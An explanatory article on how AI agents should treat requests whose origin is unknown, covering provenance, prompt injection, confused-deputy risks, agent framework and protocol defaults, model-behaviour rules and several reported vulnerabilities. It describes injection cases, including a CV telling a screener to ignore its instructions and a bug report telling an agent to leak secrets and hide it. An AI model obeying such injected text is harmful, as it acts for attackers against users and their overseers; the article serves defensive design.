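# Default trust for AI agent requests and actions of unknown origin

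## What it means for a request to have no known origin

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by calling tools, such as those for searching a mailbox, editing a file, running a command or sending a payment. Its principals are the people, organisations or other agents whose instructions it should follow. Much of the text an agent reads while it works comes from somebody else, in web pages, emails, documents, saved notes and reports from other agents. Some of that text contains requests. Whether the agent should carry them out depends a good deal on who wrote them, and the system often has no reliable record of that.

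Provenance is the record of where a piece of data or a request came from and what has happened to it since. A request has unknown origin when nobody recorded its provenance, the record was lost, or nobody can verify it. The software must still handle the request, and the level of trust it gives is its default trust. A system fails open if it allows an action when the information needed to decide is missing, and fails closed if it refuses. Every agent with a tool has such a default, even if its developers never considered one, because a program that doesn't check origin runs the tool.

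### How text reaches the model

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic cycle of an agent, called the agent loop. A conversation opens with a system message, which gives the developer's standing instructions, and a user message, which states the task. The application sends both to the model with a list of available tools. The model returns either an answer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. The model does not run tools itself, so the application decides whether to execute the call, adds the result to the conversation as a tool message, and sends the whole history back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

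Each message therefore has a role: system, user, tool, or assistant for the model's own output. But the application joins the conversation into a single string before the model processes it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library, shows how a list of messages becomes one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text a model works on), with special tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins. These markers work because the model was trained with them. Two models built from the same base can use different markers, and either would perform much worse with the other's.

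A marker records the slot where the application placed the text, not who wrote it. A stranger's email, a colleague's email and a row from the company's own database can all come back as tool messages. The user role doesn't reliably identify the author either. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent builds its first prompt, which includes messages in the user role that the user never typed. One gives the working directory and the user's command shell, and another gathers "user instructions" from several sources. This is fine as engineering, but a rule such as "obey whatever is in the user role" would cover much more than the user's words.

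*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that the source of an instruction in an agent's prompt is hard to assess, whereas a browser can usually tell which site supplied a web page's scripts because they load from explicit addresses over an encrypted connection. The model cannot be relied on to work out the source from the text, either. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, and that they follow the style when it conflicts with the marker that labels the speaker.

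### One invoice, four histories

Suppose a company runs an accounts assistant, an agent with access to a mailbox, a notes file and a payment tool. The agent finds a line in its notes that says "invoice 118 approved, pay account ending 41". What it should do next depends on how the line got there.

The user, who is a principal, may have typed the request. If that user has authority to approve invoices, the payment can go ahead within the limits the company sets for them.

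The line may have come from a supplier's email. A supplier can say which account it wants to be paid into, but it can't approve its own invoice. The email justifies looking up invoice 118, comparing the account number with the one on file, and preparing a payment for someone to approve. However, *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats actions that follow outside content as authorised if the user has explicitly delegated trust to that content (for example, "follow this recipe"), but only within the scope of the delegation. If a user told the assistant to pay this supplier's invoices up to £500 as they arrive, the supplier's emails have some authority over payments, but not to change the bank account, because the user didn't mention that.

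A subagent, an agent given part of the task by another agent, may also have written the line while summarising a week of correspondence. The wording is then the subagent's, but the substance came from whatever it read. "Approved" might summarise a message from the finance director or hopeful phrasing from the supplier. Permission should depend on those underlying messages, and where the summary mixes several, the cautious course is to trust it only as much as the least trusted of them.

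In the last history, the notes file contains the same line as in the other three, but no record of where it came from. The assistant can pay, refuse, or stop and ask, and its default determines which it does. Even a strict default can allow it to search for the invoice, since searching takes little effort and harms nobody. For a payment, it is sensible to give the line no more authority than the least trusted party who could have put text into the file. If only the user can write there, the missing record hardly matters. But if the assistant copies passages from incoming email into its notes, anyone with the company's email address could have written the line.

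### How the record comes to be missing

Sometimes a request's origin is unknown because it was never recorded. If a notes tool saves the text and date of each note but not its author, inspecting the file later cannot reveal who wrote a request in it.

In other systems, the record exists at first, but a later step drops it. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so long conversations need shortening. Bolin explains that Codex does this by compaction, which replaces the conversation with a smaller list of items that represents it. In an early version, the model wrote a summary, and the software used it as the input for later turns. The supplier's email starts in a tool message that at least marks it as outside material, but after a step like this its content is only part of a summary that the model wrote. Codex now uses a dedicated service that returns an encrypted item in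 place of the old history. A log elsewhere may still hold the original email, so somebody investigating the payment may be able to trace it, but the assistant deciding whether to pay cannot see that log.

Other requests arrive with a claim of origin that nobody can check. A note might read "approved by the finance director, pay account ending 41", but anyone can type that. Ye and colleagues count such declarations, including a sentence saying that the text below comes from the user, among the cues that affect who a model perceives as the speaker. A formal provenance field is no better if the wrong party can fill it in, or if the agent can edit it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat how a system produces a record and how that record is protected against later changes as separate properties. They found little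 reporting of records that would reveal tampering.

These failures need different fixes. The notes tool needs an author field, and compaction needs to keep that field, since it doesn't help if summaries drop it. The finance director's approval needs something like a signature.

### Prompt injection, and the difference between origin and safety

The best-known danger here is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads are meant to make it act for someone other than its principal. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. Without any access to the system, a candidate adds hidden text telling it to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. Database software solved a similar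 problem, in which attackers slipped commands into form fields, by keeping commands and data apart in the query. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

Even with the risk of prompt injection, whether a request's origin is known does not determine whether the request is safe or hostile. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and confirmed 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The method finds only known wordings, so the true figure is higher by an unknown amount, but most text on the web clearly carries no attack. Text that resembles an attack may also be harmless. When Google scanned for injections, false positives overwhelmed the early results, and many of the matches came from research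 papers.

The site's own operator had placed about 81% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in that search, while comments and other posts by visitors made up less than 2%. A perfect record of which text came from each page's owner would therefore have marked most of the injections as authentic. Software projects raise the same difficulty, since a coding agent may know which file it is reading and still follow harmful instructions in it. Coding agents follow project documentation by design, and *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) examines how instructions planted there lead them to leak private data.

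A trusted sender can also be wrong. The user might have typed 41 instead of 14. Costa and colleagues note that models misread intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy. Provenance concerns only whose authority is behind a request. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between what influenced an action and what justified it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. A complete trace of the invoice payment could show that the note led to the transfer without showing whether anybody had approved it.

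### Refusing by default, and the confused deputy

Computer security had an answer to missing information long before language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists fail-safe defaults among its eight design principles, meaning that a system should start from no access and identify the conditions that permit it. The paper argues that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people quickly notice, while a mistake in a mechanism that lists what to forbid tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the accounts assistant wrongly holds back a payment, the supplier will call within weeks, but a payment it wrongly sends will look like every other transfer in the ledger.

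A related principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, which calls for "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". An agent that works from a single stream of text has no such method, so it must rely on its default far more than the systems of 1975 did. Saltzer and Schroeder saw their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and a violation as a reason to examine the design more closely.

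The other classic idea comes from an accident described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). A company selling time on shared computers had a compiler, a program that translates source code, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that directory, found that it could, and let it overwrite the billing records.

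No component had malfunctioned. The compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own licence, and it had, in Hardy's words, "no way to keep them apart". His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a token for the output file, so a user without a token for the billing file could not direct output to it.

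The accounts assistant is in the compiler's position. It holds the company's payment credentials, the note supplies an account number, and the bank finds the credentials valid. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", because designers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only limit the damage from a language model. He recommends a rule from an exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the assistant could not make a payment while processing the supplier's email, since suppliers cannot make payments from the company's account. The rule gives no answer for the note with no history, because there is no party whose privileges the assistant could drop to. Somebody has to set a default by deciding in advance whom an unsigned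 note counts as coming from.

### Why designers still choose permissive defaults

Permissive defaults persist partly out of habit, even though the case for refusing is fifty years old. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) observe that system designers long treated authorisation as a stand-in for trust, expecting a program to behave once it had passed its checks. That expectation fails for agents, because an agent that reads something hostile may then misbehave while keeping its permissions.

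Compatibility is a stronger reason, and the web provides a precedent. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is already logged in, such as a webmail service. The receiving site can defend itself by checking the Referer header, which names the page the request came from. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) explains that a site has no defence if it accepts requests without the header, because an attacker can suppress it, but refusing them shuts out real users whose requests arrive without one. Barth (2009) put the share of users who legitimately lacked the header at 3%. Most sites that relied on the header accepted requests without it, and when Barth showed them the attacks, they replied that they could not lock out those users.

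Agents often start with vague tasks and get further instructions from tool descriptions and add-on skills as they work, so a blanket refusal to act on text they find would disable features that people use.

One option is to ask a person before acting on the request. Hoehrmann (2009) made a similar point in the same mailing-list discussion, arguing that a server can request more information before accepting or rejecting a request. Barth (2009) replied that a site would have to protect every request that changes anything, and that users could not practically re-enter their credentials each time. The same objection would apply to an assistant that makes forty payments a day, though asking only about payments with no recorded approval is a much smaller burden.

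Most unlabelled text is harmless, so a permissive default works nearly every day, but this supports the default less than it seems to. The rate of attacks across the web is a poor guide to the rate in the inbox of an agent that can move money, because attackers have a reason to write to that agent. One bad transfer can also do more harm than a great many delays.

Across 283,945 advertisement views, Barth and colleagues found that the Referer header was often missing on ordinary connections but rarely on encrypted ones. A strict check, which refuses any request without the header, would have worked for 99.9% of the users they observed on encrypted connections. On ordinary connections, the same check would have refused many legitimate requests.

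## What specifications and software do when the origin is missing

Agent developers must choose what to do when the origin is unknown, as website operators did when the Referer header was missing. Several have published their defaults. A published default shows what the developer intended, but the software may behave differently, and a model may not follow the rule. Microsoft has two official documents that give opposite defaults for the same feature.

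### A forgotten label in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026 Microsoft announced FIDES, an experimental feature for the Python version of Agent Framework, its library for building agents. FIDES builds on research by Costa and colleagues and can give each piece of content two labels. The integrity label, trusted or untrusted, shows how far the content may influence actions. The confidentiality label shows who may receive it, and can be public, private or "user identity", which covers credentials and personal details.

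FIDES keeps a running label for everything the model has read. The label always keeps the more restrictive value, so one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted. Before each tool call, FIDES compares the label with the conditions the developer has set for that tool. These conditions matter most for sinks, the tools or channels through which data has an outside effect, such as sending email or writing a file. If a call breaks a condition, FIDES blocks it or, if the developer prefers, asks a person.

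Suppose the developer of the accounts assistant sets its payment tool to refuse untrusted content, but forgets to label the output of the tool that reads notes. The assistant opens the unsigned note about invoice 118 and tries to pay.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the feature on 20 May, says that the output of an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. The payment would therefore go through. Microsoft listed this default as a limitation and asked developers whether a stricter one would be worth the trade-off.

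Microsoft's documentation, as of June, gives the stricter default. The `default_integrity` setting applies to unlabeled tool results and is initially set to untrusted, so FIDES would block the payment.

The documentation is the better guide to current versions because it is more recent and gives the setting's name and initial value. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the official notes for October to mid-November, lists many changes to FIDES and none to this default. But the announcement still gave the old rule in September. A developer can avoid relying on the default by setting the value explicitly, or can test an installed version by calling an unlabelled tool and then one that refuses untrusted content.

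The documentation also has a rule that a tool with no label of its own takes the combined label of its inputs, which is hard to reconcile with the untrusted default. The rule works for a tool that summarises text, since a summary of an untrusted email should be untrusted, but it works badly for a tool that fetches new material. If the user types a supplier's name and an unlabelled tool searches the web for it, the results would inherit the trust of the user's query, whereas under `default_integrity` they would be untrusted. Microsoft doesn't explain which rule takes precedence, but it recommends that developers declare the integrity of any tool that brings in outside data, which avoids the conflict.

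### Why "public" fails open

Microsoft describes its labels for data of unknown origin, untrusted and public, as secure by default. This is true for actions, because untrusted is the most restrictive integrity label. But public is the least restrictive confidentiality label, so a secret with no label is treated as public.

The accounts assistant might also answer questions on a public support forum, using a tool that the developer allows to post only public content. If the developer forgot to label the tool that looks up suppliers' bank details, those details would arrive as untrusted and public. The payment tool would not run, but the forum tool would accept the details because it checks only whether content is public. FIDES's audit log records the calls that FIDES blocks or sends for approval, so the leak would not appear there.

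The developer could also make the forum tool reject untrusted content. That would stop this leak, but it would also stop the assistant from answering strangers' questions, which are untrusted too. The example agent in Microsoft's documentation has the same problem because it reads bug reports from the public and posts replies. Its comment tool therefore limits how confidential the content can be but doesn't ban untrusted content.

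A strict default for confidentiality would treat unlabelled output as private. A forgotten label on a currency converter would then make the whole context private, and the assistant could not post to the forum for the rest of the run. Microsoft lets the developer choose the default through the `default_confidentiality` setting. For an agent that can read secrets, private is the better value, with explicit labels on public sources.

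The two halves of the default also differ in how soon a developer will notice a mistake. Unless the developer turns the feature off, FIDES hides untrusted tool results from the main model and gives it a reference such as `var_abc123` instead. To use the text, the agent must inspect it through a logged tool or send it to a second model that has no tools. If the developer hasn't set up that second model, the agent gets placeholder text back. A missing label therefore soon stops the agent from doing its job, which is the kind of visible failure Saltzer and Schroeder wanted from mechanisms that grant permission. A secret labeled public causes no such failure, so the developer may not notice the mistake until someone finds the secret on the forum.

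FIDES has only two integrity labels, so it cannot distinguish a note of unknown origin from an email known to come from a supplier. If the developer has chosen to ask a person about blocked calls, that person sees the tool's name and the label that caused the block. They would learn that the payment depends on untrusted content, but not that the content was treated as untrusted because its label was missing. Someone who knew that could look up who wrote the note or fix the tool.

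### Messages without labels and tools without conditions

The untrusted default covers tool results. For any other content item without a label, Microsoft documents the default as trusted and public, and describes this as safe for data that the developer controls. But a missing label doesn't show that the developer controls the data, because the developer may have forgotten to label an outsider's text.

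When an application saves a conversation and reloads it the next day, the supplier's email may return without its label. Microsoft's general safety guidance for the framework is stricter, and treats a session restored from an untrusted source as untrusted input. Amazon Web Services' *Security design principles* is broader, and tells developers to treat every input as untrusted, including what an agent reads from memory and what other agents send it.

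Microsoft has since narrowed this gap. Version 1.26.0, released on 13 November 2026, classifies replayed messages conservatively if they have no provenance stamp, according to Releasebot's copy of the notes. Before acting on any approvals in a saved history, it also rejects the history if someone has changed it or archived only part of it. A new optional function lets the application classify messages from context providers, which add material such as memories or search results to the prompt. A week earlier, version 1.25.0 made FIDES fail closed if a tool's security policy was invalid.

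Tools also have a default when the developer hasn't set any conditions. In Microsoft's example, an attacker's bug report tells the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents. The file-reading tool has no rule about untrusted content, and it runs. FIDES stops the attack at the next step because the file's contents are private and the comment tool accepts only public content. This example suggests that a tool without conditions can run in an untrusted context. However, the settings include a list of tools "allowed to run even when the context is untrusted", which suggests that tools not on the list, such as the file reader, cannot. Because the default is unclear, developers should set conditions on every tool that matters.

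Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* offers a good way to decide which tools those are. It advises developers to assume that an injected instruction or a model's mistake can make an agent do anything a user's prompt can. For the accounts assistant, that includes making any payment its credentials allow.

These defaults apply only if the developer turns FIDES on. According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES is available only in Python, and Microsoft advises developers using .NET to require human approval for high-risk tools.

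### Missing permission in Agent libOS

FIDES starts with the content and checks its origin, while *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that starts with the action. The system sits between an agent and the resources the agent uses, and it checks capabilities, which are like the tokens Hardy proposed for the confused compiler. Each capability names a resource, the operations its holder may perform on it, and limits such as an expiry date.

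An operation can go ahead only if all the following conditions hold:

- The process making the request is live.
- It holds a capability for the operation.
- The operation falls within any ceiling set for the current task.
- A fixed policy or a person approves it.
- There is enough budget left.
- It goes through one of the system's own controlled operations.

Every condition must hold, so meeting one does not make up for failing another. A real approval from the finance director would not let the accounts assistant pay if it had no capability for payments. Zhang keeps records of what happened separate from permissions, and writes that evidence "explains a decision but never grants authority". An attacker who writes "approved" into the notes therefore gives the assistant no new permissions.

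This design reduces how much depends on a request's origin, but doesn't remove the problem. If the assistant properly holds a capability to pay suppliers, a forged note might still lead it to pay the wrong invoice. The system therefore also tracks labels and sources, and can require a minimum level of integrity for an operation. Permission to send data to a recipient doesn't raise the data's integrity, so data cleared for sharing can still fall below that minimum.

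Even here, one missing value is permissive. If the host, meaning the application that runs the agent, leaves out the field that limits a task's outside effects, the system adds no further restriction. An empty list forbids every outside effect. In an older version of the format, an empty list meant no restriction, and the system preserves that meaning when it converts old records. Developers could easily confuse "nothing specified" with "nothing permitted". Microsoft chose the strict meaning in a similar case. In the .NET release of early November, an empty list of permitted web hosts blocks every request from a declarative workflow.

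Zhang applies similar caution to missing outcomes. If the system crashes after sending a payment request but before receiving confirmation, it marks the result as unknown and does not automatically resend the request.

### What protocols check

Protocols for connecting agents mostly deal with who is connecting. Knowing that doesn't reveal who wrote the text that arrives.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to servers that provide tools and data. Its November 2025 revision requires servers that communicate over HTTP to check the Origin header, in which a browser names the site whose page made a request. Barth, Jackson and Mitchell proposed the header in a 2008 paper as an alternative to Referer. The check protects against DNS rebinding, an attack in which a malicious site changes the address behind its own domain name so that a visitor's browser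 connects to a server on the visitor's own computer. If the header is present and invalid, the MCP server must refuse the request. This rule does not cover requests without the header, so a server may accept them.

There are good reasons to accept requests without an Origin header. Programs other than browsers usually don't send one, so refusing these requests would shut out a large share of ordinary MCP clients. The check still works against DNS rebinding, because that attack depends on the victim's browser. Browsers attach the header to the POST requests that carry MCP messages, and a script on the malicious page cannot remove it. But an attacker who can reach the server with their own program can omit or forge the header, so the check cannot replace authentication.

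MCP makes authentication optional, and a server that doesn't require it will accept requests from anyone who can reach it. If a server does require authentication, it will reject any request without a valid access token. MCP also requires clients to treat a server's descriptions of how its tools behave, such as a claim that a tool only reads data, as untrusted unless they trust the server.

Software that uses MCP adds its own defaults. In Agent Framework, developers can list the MCP tools that never need human approval, but until recently they could not explicitly set what happens with the rest. Version 1.24.0 added a setting for this and a warning for developers who leave it out, but kept the existing default. The warning is a limited fix, but it alerts developers to the default without breaking agents already in use.

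Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different organisations give each other tasks. Each agent publishes a description of itself, called an Agent Card, which lists any authentication it requires. The receiving server must check every request against those requirements, so it refuses requests that lack required credentials. If the card lists no requirements, the server has nothing to check. Any identity information is in the HTTP headers, separate from the message. Messages from the client always have the role "user", even when the client is another agent passing on a supplier's email, so this role, like the roles inside a prompt, does not identify the author.

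Some protocols are deliberately open by default. Trusted Shops' *Security* sets out rules for a protocol through which agents send requests to a trust authority. The authority must serve requests that have no Authorization header, and may not make access depend on identification. The protocol places more emphasis on verifying the source of responses, and uses signatures on them to guard against a compromised website. This arrangement is sensible for looking things up but would be a poor choice for a payment service.

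### Rules written for models

Software can check a label or a token, but a model has to judge text by what is in the prompt. AI companies have written rules for how models should do this.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules above those of developers and users. In the December 2025 version, tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information unless a developer or user delegates authority to them.

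Under this rule, the accounts assistant should not pay an invoice merely because a note tells it to. Text in a tool result has no authority by default, but unmarked text in a user message may receive the user's authority. For example, if an application pastes a supplier's email into a user message without quotation marks or other formatting, the email looks like something the user wrote. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in specially marked blocks or in a structured format such as JSON.

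Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers that build products on Claude) and users. Everyone else is a non-principal, and Claude should treat their instructions as information. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, then act on what its principals want.

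The constitution also covers stored text like the assistant's notes file. It tells Claude to match its trust to the security of the channel and never to assume a channel is fully secure. A file that only Claude can write to is usually safer than one that users can edit, but how much safer depends on how easily others could influence its contents. By that standard, notes that include passages copied from incoming email deserve less trust, even if only the assistant can write to the file.

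When Claude gives part of a task to subagents, it acts as their operator or user, and their reports are information without a principal's authority. Under the constitution, if an agent passes on an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved. Claude should also check consequential approvals against other information, especially where the action is harmful or irreversible. For example, if a subagent reports that invoice 118 is approved, Claude should find the finance director's message before paying.

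### Why requests for caution need less proof

Text in a conversation is sometimes attributed to someone more senior than its apparent author, such as a paragraph in a user's message that is labeled as coming from the operator. Under the constitution, Claude should be wary of giving such text more than a user's level of trust, but it can be less wary if the text contains instructions to be safer or more cautious.

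In the constitution's example, the operator has allowed Claude to swear, but the user's turn contains a request not to, supposedly from the operator. Claude can comply without knowing who wrote it, because it would stop swearing if the user asked. The origin would matter if the request were for something only the operator can permit.

This reasoning applies to other systems too. A system can consider everyone who might have written a request and what each of them is entitled to ask for. If all of them are entitled to make the request, the system doesn't need to know who did. Requests for restraint pass this test more often, because even people with little authority can usually ask a system to do less on their behalf. Capability systems have similar rules. In Agent libOS, an explicit denial overrides a permission, and a process that passes on its authority can narrow it but not widen it.

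The costs of a mistake also support the asymmetry. Suppose that paying on a false request would lose £1,000, while ignoring a real one would cause a delay costing £10. If *p* is the probability that the request is real, paying is worthwhile only if 10*p* is greater than 1,000(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above 99%. Now suppose that the request is to hold a payment. Holding it saves £1,000 if the warning is real and costs £10 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 1%. The same unsigned note could therefore justify holding a payment even if it fell far short of justifying one.

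The Model Spec leads to a similar result because it treats text without authority as information. A tool result with the warning "this command deletes the customer database" has no authority to instruct the model, but it describes a risk that the user would want the model to consider. The model can pause because of that risk, whoever wrote the warning.

Applying the asymmetry widely creates two problems. First, the constitution's example concerns text in the user's turn, where the least trusted likely author is the user, a principal. The author of a web page or a supplier's email may have no authority, so a stranger's request to stop work is still only information. Second, an agent that obeyed every such request would be easy to sabotage. For example, a company could write to the accounts assistant and ask it to hold all payments to a competitor.

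Requests can also sound cautious while serving an attacker. The malicious bug report in Microsoft's example ends by telling the agent not to mention the instruction in its reply. This seems to ask the agent to do less, but its purpose is to hide a theft from the user. Messages such as "don't send the fraud alert" or "skip the backup" also ask the agent to do less. The test is whether following the request would leave the principals safer and still able to correct a mistake. Holding one payment and telling the user passes this test, unlike cancelling it silently.

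### Two precedents in Windows

Windows has faced missing labels for much longer, and Microsoft chose different defaults for two of its mechanisms.

Windows Vista introduced integrity levels for programs and for objects such as files. Ordinary programs run at medium, programs with administrator rights at high, and programs exposed to hostile material, such as parts of a web browser, can run at low. By default, a program cannot modify an object with a higher level than its own. Most objects have no integrity label. Windows treats these as medium, according to Microsoft's documentation, so low-integrity programs cannot change them.

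Choosing the middle level let Microsoft add the protection without labelling every existing file or disrupting ordinary programs. The default policy restricts writing but lets a low-integrity program read any file it otherwise has permission to open. So Windows, like FIDES, by default protects against unwanted changes more than against leaks. However, the Windows label protects the object a program is trying to change, whereas an integrity label in an agent describes the text that might be prompting the change. Windows does not lower a program's level when it reads a low-integrity file, so it would not detect that a supplier's email had influenced a payment.

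The Mark of the Web is closer to the agent's problem because it records origin. Windows attaches it to files that arrive from the internet, and Office uses it to block macros, which are small programs inside documents. If the mark is missing, Office skips that block and applies its ordinary macro settings. According to Microsoft's documentation, the mark works only on NTFS-formatted drives, so a downloaded file can lose it by passing through a USB stick in another format. The file then can't be distinguished from one the user created. An administrator can protect against macros in unmarked files by disabling macros in all files, but this also blocks useful macros.

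The table lists each default and who can change it.

| System | What is missing | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework with FIDES, tool result | Label | Untrusted and public in the documentation; trusted and public in the May 2026 announcement | Application developer, through settings or labels |
| Agent Framework with FIDES, other content | Label | Trusted and public; since version 1.26.0, a conservative label for replayed messages with no provenance stamp | Application developer, through labels |
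| Agent libOS | Capability | Refuse | Host application, by granting one |
| Agent libOS | Limit on a task's outside effects | No further restriction | Host application, by setting a limit |
| MCP over HTTP | Origin header | Server may accept; it must refuse an invalid header | Server operator |
| MCP | Access token | Accept, unless the server requires authentication | Server operator |
| A2A | Credentials | Refuse if the Agent Card requires them | Server operator |
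| Trusted Shops protocol | Authorization header | Serve the request | Nobody who follows the protocol |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Authority behind quoted text or tool output | Treat instructions as information | Developer or user, by delegating authority |
| Anthropic's constitution | Proof that text in the user's turn came from the operator or Anthropic | No more than user-level trust, with less wariness about requests for caution | Operator, by giving users more trust |
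| Windows integrity levels | Label on an object | Medium | Anyone with permission to relabel the object |
| Mark of the Web in Office | Mark on a file | Ordinary macro settings | Administrator, by disabling macros in all files |

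## Security incidents caused by trusting an unchecked origin

Permissive defaults have led to security faults in widely used software. In the cases below, a program accepted a request without checking who sent it, because the request had a feature that legitimate requests usually have, such as a connection from the same computer. Ordinary prompt injection differs in that the system may correctly record that some text came from a stranger's web page, but the model follows it anyway.

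Most of the evidence comes from researchers who found a fault, demonstrated it on their own systems and reported it to the developer. Their reports can prove that a fault existed, especially if the developer confirms it or somebody else reproduces it, but not how common such faults are. They rarely show whether criminals used the faults. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against the faults they report, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger.

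### Trusting whatever can connect

Developers often run an MCP server on their own computer. MCP has a rule about the Origin header because a script on a web page can connect to such a server, though it is easy to assume that only the developer's own software can.

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases, did not fully follow the guidance. *PT-2026-49089 · Google · Mcp Toolbox For Databases* (2026), a Positive Technologies vulnerability record from June, explains that before version 0.25.0, developers had no way to make the server check the requested host. This left the server open to DNS rebinding, so a malicious page could have reached any database tools the developer had set up. The record credits Jonathan Leitschuh with finding the flaw and rates its severity at 9.4 out of 10. It does not describe a known attack.

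Google's fix in version 0.25.0 added a setting for permitted hosts beside an existing one for permitted origins, but both accept everything unless the developer changes them. According to Positive Technologies, this avoids breaking existing setups, which is also why website operators accepted requests without a Referer header. OSV's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026), an entry for the same flaw in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, adds that the server prints a warning at startup if either setting accepts everything. The warning may help a developer who starts the server by hand, but it does little if a script starts the server in the background and nobody reads the output.

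Changing the settings did not protect everyone, either. The older of the server's connection methods still sent a fixed header that allowed any website to read its responses through a browser. Google had accidentally left the header in when it added the settings, according to GCVE's *GHSA-7pf3-8xx7-rvhf* (2026), a record from May that rates the flaw critical. The flaw affected only clients that used this method under the protocol's November 2024 version.

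In November 2025, Cato Networks (2025) reported that the parts of Anthropic's own MCP toolkit that register applications and issue access tokens accepted requests from any web domain by default, and that the toolkit did not strictly check where it sent users afterwards. Cato Networks describes a hypothetical case, not a customer incident, in which a developer who is signed in to a company's systems visits a malicious site. As in cross-site request forgery, requests from the developer's signed-in browser are accepted as if the developer had consented to them. Tokens in such a setup often let their holder copy source code and start software builds.

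*gitlab-mcp*, a community project with more than 200,000 downloads, connects agents to the code-hosting service GitLab. Pluto Security's *How We Made a GitLab MCP Server Hand Us Its Own Access* reports that one of the server's connection methods required no authentication, so anyone who could connect could use every tool. That method was the default when people ran the server in Docker, a common way of packaging software. One tool could read any file available to the server, including the one that held its GitLab access token. Pluto Security demonstrated the theft of the token and rated the flaw's severity 9.8.

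These defaults may matter more as the protocol changes. Before MCP's July 2026 revision, Meiri, who leads an AI security research group at the internet company Akamai, argued that the revision would leave developers to build the critical security boundaries themselves. Developers who rely on a toolkit for those boundaries get whatever its defaults provide.

Network location can also be misleading for a server behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside traffic and passes it on. If the proxy and the server run on the same computer, outside connections appear local to the server, so a rule that lets local connections skip the login lets everyone skip it. The proxy can add a header with the original address, but the server must accept that header only from the proxy, since any client can write one.

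An agent's trust policy needs to define what counts as local. GitLab's July advisory *GHSA-9c3v-684m-579c* (2026) describes the "trusted-operator model" of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that operators control through a gateway. Under this model, OpenClaw trusts authenticated gateway operators, installed plugins and features designed to run things locally, unless a request crosses another boundary, such as an approval or a sandbox. The flaw reported in the advisory is of a different kind, in which OpenClaw could forward login credentials when a server redirected it. The trusted-operator policy is reasonable on a personal laptop, where anyone who can run programs can usually already read the owner's files. It would be unsafe on a shared server, or anywhere that proxied traffic could pass for local traffic.

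### Claude for Chrome: trusting the page

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, lets Claude read web pages and act on sites where the user is signed in. The extension accepts some requests from Anthropic's website, claude.ai. Between December 2025 and May 2026, three security companies told Anthropic about ways someone else could make those requests.

Koi found that the extension accepted prompts from any subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA from Arkose Labs with a cross-site scripting flaw, which let outsiders run scripts inside its page. Together, the two faults let any website send Claude prompts "as if the user wrote them", with no click or permission request.

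The Claude Chrome extension had more than 3 million users. The flaw affected versions before 1.0.41, according to Bastion's *ShadowPrompt*. An attacker could have taken access tokens for Gmail, read files in Google Drive, exported chat histories and sent emails, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. BeyondMachines says the flaw was reported to Anthropic on 26 December 2025. Anthropic had a fix by the time The Hacker News (2026) covered the flaw in March as one that "could have been exploited". After the fix, the extension accepted a single source instead of every subdomain, and the CAPTCHA no longer had the scripting flaw, according to Xcitium's *Critical Zero-Click Prompt-Injection Flaw Discovered in Claude Chrome Extension*.

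The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concludes that a product's trust boundary includes every origin its code trusts, including another company's component on the vendor's own subdomain. Shortening the list of trusted origins reduced the number of pages that could endanger users. But the extension still identified only the page, and several programs can run inside one page.

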